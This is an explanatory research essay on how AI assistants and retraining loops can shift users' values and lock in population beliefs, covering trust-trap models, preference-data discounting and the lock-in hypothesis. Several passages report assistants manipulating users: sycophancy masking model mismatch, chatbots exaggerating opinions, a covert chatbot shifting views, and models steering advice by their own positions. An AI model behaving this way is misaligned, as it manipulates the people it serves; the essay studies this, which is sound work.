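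The paper proves that the total loss rises with α, so in a steadily changing world any fixed strength above zero adds to the loss. The loss is small at the default settings, where the user and assistant together fall about 2% short of the maximum utility under the paper's formula, compared with 0.3% for a user on her own. With α at 0.5, the user and assistant fall about 13% short.

### Sudden shocks and the trust trap

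Surroundings can also change suddenly, as when someone emigrates or a new technology eliminates her profession. Tomašev and colleagues simulated users paired with assistants, moved *E* suddenly by 0.8, and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer at higher α. It slowed sharply when α was above about 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, meaning the assistant was persuasive and its model was out of date.

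In a harsher test, they moved *E* by 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. Users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, but users with α at 0.5 stayed far from the new *E* and kept using their assistants heavily.

The paper's stability proof shows that every displacement eventually dies away if the surroundings stop changing after the shock and all the rates are positive, even though the paper describes the second group as trapped. With the other rates at their default values, the equations for a single user show that her distance from *E* at the end of the run is a little over a third of the size of the shock and still shrinking. That distance halves about every 89 steps, compared with 31 steps at α = 0.1 and 14 with no assistant. The shock simulations are therefore evidence of a long delay in recovery. The shortfall would be permanent only if something held the assistant's model in place or the surroundings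 kept changing.

Heavy use continued because of what the paper calls a trust trap. In the model, the chance that someone relies on her assistant is

P(use) = e^(−γd²)

where *d* is the gap between her values and the assistant's model, and γ (gamma) is 5 by default. The formula doesn't contain *E*. If the two of them drift out of date together, they still agree with each other, so she has no reason to stop. In the example of steady change, she uses the assistant 99.8% of the time at every level of α. Retention figures would give a developer no warning.

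Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape. Tomašev and colleagues use a number *s* between 0 and 1 to represent how much of the gap sycophancy hides from the user, replacing γ with γ(1 − *s*). If an assistant learns very slowly, with λ at 0.005, the gap under steady change grows to 0.4. A user who notices the whole gap relies on the assistant 45% of the time. If *s* is 0.8, she relies on it 85% of the time, although it understands her no better.

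However, the equations cover only half of this trap. The paper argues that trust leads to heavy use and heavy use to more influence, but in its simulation α stays the same however much the person uses the assistant. Use affects only how many tasks she delegates. In the simulation, the assistant would influence a user just as strongly after she stopped using it.

### How much of the harm the model assumes

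*E* is by definition the best set of values to have, so any delay in reaching it counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that surroundings can change for the worse, for example when a society stops protecting human rights, and that an assistant that held people to their earlier values might then protect them. The same lag of 0.08 would then be a benefit, but the equations include nothing that distinguishes the two situations.

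The basic model also allows the assistant to pull the user only towards her past values, because *M*, apart from its first guess, is an average of those values. This pull is bound to do harm when *E* moves away from the past. Delegation can't make up for it, because the assistant acts on *M*, which trails even further behind *E* than she does. A real assistant might tell her about a change in her profession before she noticed it, but the model can't account for this. It also leaves out influence that pushes her beyond her current views, such as that of a chatbot that learns to exaggerate her opinions because she rewards exaggeration. The results could therefore be too pessimistic about some assistants and too optimistic about others.

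Nobody has estimated the rates from real people either, and a step doesn't correspond to any particular length of time, so the numbers don't predict how far any real user will lag. They are useful for comparing designs and for showing which measurements would miss the problem.

The case without correction from experience suggests a way to estimate α. Volunteers could agree to use an assistant that starts with a random guess about some harmless tastes, such as whether they prefer mystery novels or histories. Months later, everyone would choose from the same list without its help. Because the guesses were random, any tendency to choose what the assistant had guessed would come from the assistant. If the difference between the choices of people assigned different guesses were a tenth of the difference between those guesses, then a tenth of the guess would have become their own preference. The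 results would be less informative about moral or political values, which people may hold more firmly and which it would be wrong to alter at random.

### Relearning faster

Raising λ helps throughout the model. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the share of an initial mistake that the user adopts from a half to a fifth, and her lag under steady change from 0.08 to 0.05. Tomašev and colleagues caution that rapid updates could make a real system oscillate. For instance, a system that learns quickly might treat one bad week as a lasting change in the user's preferences.

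They also tried adapting the rates after a shock. Lowering α while the user was far from *E* let her adjust, but the assistant's model stayed at the old values and pulled her back toward them once α recovered. Raising λ at the same time largely solved this. Both adjustments depend on the user's distance from *E*, but a real system wouldn't know which values suit her and would need a proxy. Her satisfaction could serve as one, but if the system had already made her content with values that didn't suit her, her satisfaction would wrongly indicate that she had nothing to adjust to.

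Relearning is also incomplete if the developer updates only one of the places where a system stores what it has learned. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes an assistant that adapts within the current conversation, one that retrieves stored information about the user, and one whose parameters change. A newly trained model that reads an old user profile can immediately return to the old view of that user.

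A model can stop changing under retraining without having learned what people want. Researchers call a model performatively stable if it fits the data that its own use produces. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) explains that further retraining then leaves it unchanged. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to reward models and adds that repeated rounds of RLHF may not converge at all, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the chatbot trained on it. If a reward model does stop changing, it might match its users because it learned what they wanted or because they adapted to it.

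*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to estimate how much of a prediction comes from the system's own influence. In the simplest version, people's average response is *s* + *bf*, where *f* is the platform's current prediction, *s* is the part of the response that doesn't depend on the platform, and *b* is the strength of the feedback. Retraining makes that response the next prediction. Suppose a platform predicts that a user will watch a video for 6 minutes, then predicts 5 after retraining and 4.5 after retraining again. The second change is half the first, so *b* is 0.5 and *s* is 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 minutes. With further retraining, the prediction would settle at 4 minutes, half of which would come from the platform's influence.

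If *b* is 1, predictions grow by *s* every round and never converge. If *b* is greater than 1, they grow by more each round, but Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty on large predictions makes them converge. When *b* is the same for every item, the penalised predictions are also proportional to *s*, so they rank items by the part that the platform didn't cause.

This is encouraging for feedback that works through prominence, where people watch a video because the platform puts it at the top. It helps less with instilled values, because a taste that the platform created last year, and that no longer depends on today's prediction, is part of *s*. The estimate also fails if tastes change between rounds. If *s* rose from 2 to 2.5 minutes before the second retraining, the predictions would be 6, 5 and 5. The second change would be zero, so the developer would conclude that there was no feedback.

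### Giving old preference data less weight

Relearning on a growing dataset can be slow, because old answers outnumber new ones. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) points out that standard methods treat a change in preferences as random error in the labels and so learn the old preferences. It proposes giving older comparisons less weight. On a dataset in which preferences changed gradually, this improved accuracy by more than 10% over the standard method, and it did no worse when preferences hardly changed.

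Discounting old data is the right correction when people have changed for their own reasons, but when the system changed them, it removes the best evidence of what they wanted before. If each month's data counts for 80% as much as the next month's, answers from a year ago have only 7% of the weight of today's. A system launched a year ago would be learning almost entirely from people who had been using it. A developer who discounts old data should keep a full copy of it and check whether the preferences that changed most are the ones the system had an incentive to change.

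### Keeping data from people the system hasn't influenced

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some theoretical support for retaining outside data. In the paper's model, an AI system produces several candidates at a time, users pick the ones they like, and the developer trains the next version on those picks. Meanwhile, users' preferences drift towards the average of what the system produces.

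If the developer trains only on users' picks, the system can end up producing a single kind of output and users wanting exactly that, which Wei and colleagues call "winner lock-in". This can happen with any kind of output that starts with a large enough advantage. Offering users more candidates at a time speeds up lock-in, because each round of picking becomes more selective. If the developer instead mixes in enough fixed reference data at every round, the system and its users reach the same end point wherever they began.

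It is uncertain how much reference data is needed for a single end point. The proof relies on a very cautious bound. Even if users choose almost at random, it guarantees a single end point only when reference data makes up more than five-sixths of the training set, though less may be enough in practice.

A drawback of a single end point is that users reach it wherever they start, so what they originally wanted has no effect on the outcome. In this model, people end up wanting the average of what the system shows them, and the reference data largely determines that average. Wei and colleagues use this to give a method for choosing reference data that steers the outcome towards a desired level of diversity. Whoever chooses the data therefore partly chooses what users will come to like. The result depends on the assumption that users have no lasting preferences of their own to pull them back,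 which is as one-sided as the assumption that *E* is always right.

It is also hard to find people the system hasn't influenced. Answers collected before launch are free of its influence, but they become outdated, and a developer who keeps relying on them has in effect frozen the model. People who have never used the system may differ from those who have. The best source is a randomly chosen group that the developer keeps off the system and replaces regularly so that its answers stay current. Even this group shows only what users would have wanted on average, not whether a particular user would have taken up mystery novels on her own.

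### Asking people after a break

A break from the system lets the developer ask the same person again without the system's influence. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, α is zero during the break, and with *w* at 0.05, experience removes half of the assistant's effect in about 14 steps. If *w* is also zero, the break has no effect because nothing else changes the user's preferences. A preference that fades during a break was probably being sustained by the system. One that survives could be a value the system instilled that now sustains itself, or one the user would have developed anyway. Comparing her group with people who never used the system can help distinguish these two cases.

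The break has to be long, since most of the opinion shift caused by the covert social-media chatbot remained after three weeks. The developer should also choose at random who takes a break, since people who volunteer may already doubt the system.

Asking users what they want has effects of its own, and Kanwal and Tran regard it as an intervention. A break from the system may also change only some of the layers of preference that they distinguish. A user who leaves the feed might stop craving videos about feuds within a week but still think of herself as someone who enjoys other people's quarrels. A single question about what she would like to watch would miss this difference, so the developer should ask about more than one layer, and in more than one form.

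When she comes back, the assistant's model still holds her old values because it has learned nothing during the break. Suppose she has moved from 1 back to 0, the value her surroundings push her toward, while the model has stayed at 1. With the default rates, she moves 35% of the way back to 1 within ten steps after she returns. The developer should therefore refit the model to the answers she gave during the break before she starts using the assistant again.

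## Checking whether a whole population can be locked in

A popular chatbot learns from all its users and answers them all with the same model. Suppose many users tell it that people get less done when they work from home, and the developer trains the next version on those conversations. When one of these users asks the new version about this, it repeats her view. She mistakes the answer for an independent opinion, becomes surer, and sounds surer in the conversations used to train the following version. Even if the chatbot has little influence on any one person, a whole population can grow more confident without learning anything new.

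Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could make false beliefs permanent across a population. They support the argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, *N* − 1 users and one AI assistant estimate an unknown number, μ (mu), such as the effect of working from home on output. At every step, each user measures μ with some random error and averages all her measurements so far. She combines this private average with the assistant's latest estimate and reports the result. The assistant combines everyone's reports and sends them its new estimate, but users don't talk to one another.

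Two trust weights control the loop. λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives to a user's report, and λ₂ is the weight a user gives to the assistant's. At a weight of 1, the recipient counts the other's evidence as equal to its own, and at 0.1 it discounts that evidence tenfold. Each report contains only an estimate and the amount of evidence behind it, so nobody can tell how much of that evidence is new.

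Suppose 100 users measure once and never again, the assistant has no evidence of its own, and both trust weights are 0.2. In the first round, the assistant counts the 100 reports as 100 × 0.2 = 20 measurements. Each user discounts those 20 to 4 and adds her own, which makes 5. In the second round, the assistant counts 100 × 5 × 0.2 = 100 measurements. Each user discounts them to 20 and adds her own, which makes 21, although nobody has measured anything since the start. In general,

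evidence claimed next = 1 + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × evidence claimed now

| Round | Evidence each user claims, both weights 0.2 | Both weights 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 21 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 85 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 341 | 1.33 |

With weights of 0.2, double counting leads each user to claim the equivalent of 341 measurements after four rounds, although only 100 exist. The double counting soon levels off if the weights are 0.05.

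The claimed evidence grows exponentially when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold the group almost certainly settles on a value other than the true one, μ, however many new measurements the users make. At or below it, everyone's estimate converges to μ. With 101 agents (100 users and the assistant), trust weights that both exceed 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

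New measurements can't rescue the group because they accumulate at a steady rate while the weight of the old estimate grows exponentially. If each user takes one new measurement per round and both weights are 0.2, the first round supplies 75% of the final estimate, the second 19%, and all later rounds together 6%. (The theorem as printed is about users' private averages, which ignore the assistant and do converge to the truth. The proof is about the combined estimates.)

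### How wrong the group would be

"False" in this theorem means anything other than exactly right. The paper doesn't give the size of the error, but it can be calculated from the equations. In the example with new measurements every round, the group would stop learning close to the truth, with a final estimate typically off by about 8% of the error in a single measurement, because even the first round averages 100 people's independent errors.

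The error could be much larger if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction, as first reports about a new disease sometimes do. Better evidence would then arrive too late to have much effect. The model's assumption that users' errors are independent rules out this case.

The theorem also applies to groups without any AI, where it overpredicts lock-in. If three friends trust each other as much as themselves, each hears two full-weight reports at every step. The evidence they claim roughly doubles each time, so the theorem predicts that they will lock in a false belief. Real friends often correct one another. They may recognise their own story when it comes back to them, and they can stop trusting someone who keeps being wrong. In the model, a user doesn't lose trust in the assistant when it contradicts her own measurements. The paper also doesn't estimate either trust weight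 from data, so it can't show whether any existing chatbot is above the threshold.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse a model in which confidence can't grow in this way. People start with one piece of evidence each, then repeatedly average their own circle's beliefs with the AI's output. They always reach a consensus, but it can give one group's evidence more than its share of the weight. Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority, and two people are ten times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. Without AI, the majority has 67% of the evidence, but that evidence gets 78% of the weight in the consensus.

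Giving the minority more weight in an AI's training could improve the consensus, but the AI has to retrain slowly enough. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if it retrains too fast, practically no choice of training weights improves the consensus across a wide range of levels of segregation and AI use. Fast retraining keeps feeding people beliefs that the AI has just shaped.

By contrast, faster relearning helped in the one-person model of Tomašev and colleagues. The two results are compatible because faster relearning helps a system keep up with an individual, while slower retraining preserves independent evidence in a group. A developer could update each user's profile quickly and retrain the shared model slowly.

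### A simulated population

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to see how the loop might work with opinions in ordinary language. Another copy of the model played an authority. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and stated its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs.

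A stronger model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps that together averaged about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

The instructions explain part of this result. They falsely described the authority as an expert, and the simulated people's instructions included the line "must take a unambiguous stance", with a limit of fewer than ten words. They also required the authority to pick one of the existing opinions, so a compromise between the camps was unlikely. No new evidence arrived during the 200 rounds, so the simulation shows convergence but can't show that the group would have resisted correction.

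Beliefs also change differently in language model simulations than in people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people changed their beliefs less than the models imitating them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues compared six models with 391 people who had read Reddit comments on three topics. Five of the models showed no systematic lean in either direction when given each person's real starting opinion, but the simulations were unreliable without realistic starting opinions. The Ginsburg simulation started from real Reddit opinions, but from the second round on it used the model's own output as each starting opinion, so errors could accumulate.

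### What ChatGPT users wrote about

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over a year. Qiu and colleagues reasoned that if the loop narrows people's thinking, the variety of ideas in users' messages should start falling faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

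They measured variety with a tree of about 5.4 million concepts that software had extracted from the conversations. Specific concepts sit at the tips and broad groups near the root. For two concepts drawn at random from users' messages, the program finds the smallest group that contains both. Then

diversity = 1 − log(average of all concepts ÷ concepts in that group) / log(all concepts)

Diversity ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair falls within a group of 1,000, the average ratio is 1,000 and diversity is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The main analysis kept only the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

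The data covered three version changes, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned significantly downward at all three. Other measures mostly agreed for the GPT-4 change and the first GPT-3.5 change, but were inconclusive for the second GPT-3.5 change, where one of them rose. The paper shows the size of these shifts in trend only in graphs.

A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for who they were, the date and other factors. All six measures fell with each version change. Two fell significantly, by about 0.1 per change (apparently in standard deviations), which is a small effect.

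Over the whole year, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. Light users' conversations became more varied the more they used the system, perhaps because these users were still discovering what it could do, or because those who found it unhelpful had left.

### Other explanations for the breaks

A new version can change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. Following the same people partly controls for changes in who uses it, but the same person may bring different tasks to a better model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have divided their work differently between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although they doubt this explains the gap in value-laden topics. They call the results early-stage evidence because other events around the same dates could also have caused breaks.

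The diversity measure is very sensitive to repetition. In a tree of a million concepts, suppose 99 pairs in 100 are completely unrelated and the remaining pair is the same concept twice. The average ratio is then about 10,000, and diversity falls from 1 to 0.33. A burst of questions about one election could therefore look like a large loss of variety. The researchers removed conversations whose openings appeared more than 75 times. This filter catches automated use, but it misses cases where many people ask about the same news in their own words.

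The measure also counts topics and ignores opinions. A user who argues for the death penalty and one who argues against it both contribute the concept "death penalty", so the score could stay the same even if the whole population came to agree. The score could also change because users discussed fewer topics, even if they disagreed as much as ever.

A real effect of new versions would not by itself establish the full loop, because any change in how a model writes could alter what people ask next, even if the developer hadn't trained it on users' conversations. A company could separate the effect of that training from the effect of other changes by comparing updates that used recent conversations with updates that didn't.

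### From beliefs to values

The researchers call the phenomenon "value lock-in" in their lay summary, but the theorem is about a quantity with a correct answer, μ. If there is no correct answer to how much weight to give family over career, a population can't converge on a false one in the theorem's sense. The mechanism could still apply to such values. People might treat the chatbot's agreement as independent support for a value and stop responding to their own experience.

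Convergence on values can do harm even when the average is accurate. Suppose that, after reflection, half of a chatbot's users would put family first and the other half would put career first. Above the threshold, the shared estimate outweighs everyone's own experience, so all of them end up near the middle, which suits neither half. On a question of fact, however, a group should pool everyone's evidence, provided that it counts each piece only once.

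*What is lock in*, a post from the group Formation Research, argues against locking in even values that some people consider good. It cites the philosopher William MacAskill's point that later generations may find today's values parochial, much as people now condemn slavery. The post allows a few possible exceptions, such as a lasting rule never to ban criticism, which would keep other values open to challenge.

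### Homogenised language

There is more evidence that AI makes people's language more alike than that it makes their values more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies that found style became less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and cites evidence that RLHF makes models' own writing less varied. Written text may have become less varied only because AI wrote more of it. Speech is better evidence of a change in people, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study that found an abrupt rise in spontaneous speech of words that ChatGPT favours, within two years of its release.

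People can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without adopting its values, but the change in vocabulary does show that a model can influence a population quickly, which is one half of the feedback loop.

Models can also lose variety in what they learn about people. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found that models overestimated concern about the climate among groups with little of it and underestimated it among very concerned groups. An official who relied on such a model to summarise public opinion would see less disagreement than exists.

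### When the chatbot leans one way

A population could also converge on a leaning that came from the chatbots themselves. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested models on 50 public policy questions. Every model could argue for either side when asked. When a user instead asked for help with a real decision, the models responded less to the user's stated preference, and their own positions influenced the advice just as much.

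Many models share a leaning towards whatever already exists. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović gave six chatbots 24 policy dilemmas, presenting each plan sometimes as new and sometimes as already in place. The chatbots recommended going ahead with 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a chatbot that advised against making wind turbines pause for migrating birds, but advised keeping the pause when it was already policy. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias.

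*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) looked for similar biases in moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than humans did, even when acting might have helped more people.

A bias towards existing policies would slow change, but it wouldn't protect any particular policy forever. Once a country adopted the pause for birds, the same chatbots would advise keeping it. These studies also measured only the chatbots' advice, not how often people follow it.

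### Forces against lock-in

Qiu and colleagues name several forces that could keep a population out of lock-in, including fact-checking and AI abilities that don't depend on human opinion. They leave open how strong these forces are, but the model shows what each would have to change to prevent lock-in.

Users in the model already have a constant supply of independent experience, but above the threshold it doesn't prevent lock-in. It would help if users trusted the assistant less after seeing it contradict their own experience, because that would lower λ₂.

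Fact-checkers help by bringing in evidence from outside the loop, but an article that relies on the same chatbot just repeats the old evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to tell repeated reports from new evidence. Eight repetitions of the same evidence shifted ordinarily trained models about as much as a move from 50% to 73% confidence. The new training cut this drift by about 90% and made responses to new evidence more accurate. However, the prompts stated where every report came from, and a chatbot usually can't know where a user's opinion came from.

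**Rival models.** Dividing users among separate assistants lowers *N* for each. With both weights at 0.2, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is about 4 for 100 users of one assistant. Splitting them evenly among ten assistants lowers it to about 0.4 for each, which is below the threshold. This wouldn't help services with millions of users unless trust were tiny, and it fails if the rivals learn from each other's output. The rivals may also share the same mistakes. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found that groups of AI agents that began mostly wrong settled on a confident wrong answer, and that mixing different models didn't prevent this. In the policy dilemmas, only 6.2% of the variation in advice came from differences between chatbots.

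Acemoglu and colleagues are more optimistic about specialised systems. In their model, an AI that learns about each topic only from people with first-hand evidence is always better than no AI, and replacing such systems with one global AI worsens results on at least one topic. To build a specialised system, a developer would have to know who has that evidence.

Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight, so a very large *N* may not make the threshold easy to pass. For example, a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the assistant gave each of its N − 1 users a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition would become λ₂ > 1, and users would have to trust the assistant more than themselves.

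People may also supply variety that AI systems lack. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups rewrote stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

### Telling lock-in from a temporary loss of variety

The decisive test of whether a population is locked in is how it responds to good evidence against what it believes. A fall in diversity can't settle the question, however long it lasts, because agreement can also be stable when the evidence supports it, as with the nearly universal belief that the Earth is round.

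A company could test this by adapting the earlier proposal to compare a retrained chatbot with a frozen copy. It would randomly assign whole communities, instead of individuals, to one version or the other. After some months, everyone would receive the same strong evidence against a belief that had become common. If the communities with the retrained chatbot changed their minds as much as the others, the loop had not locked the belief in. If they barely changed their minds, or did so but gradually returned to the belief while still using the chatbot, that would be evidence of lock-in.

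Researchers can also test for lock-in by measuring how much evidence it takes to change a population's belief. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in simulated populations of language models, an established belief was harder to dislodge than it had been to prevent. Researchers could look for the same asymmetry in people by giving a correction to some communities before a false claim spreads and to others afterwards.

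Without such an experiment, researchers could track a claim that most people and chatbots accepted until new findings refuted it. If heavy chatbot users were slower to change their minds than similar people who rarely use one, that would be a warning sign, though the two groups might differ in other ways. Findings can't refute a value, so the nearest equivalent is an experience or argument that reliably changes minds among people outside the loop, such as getting to know someone from a group they had looked down on.
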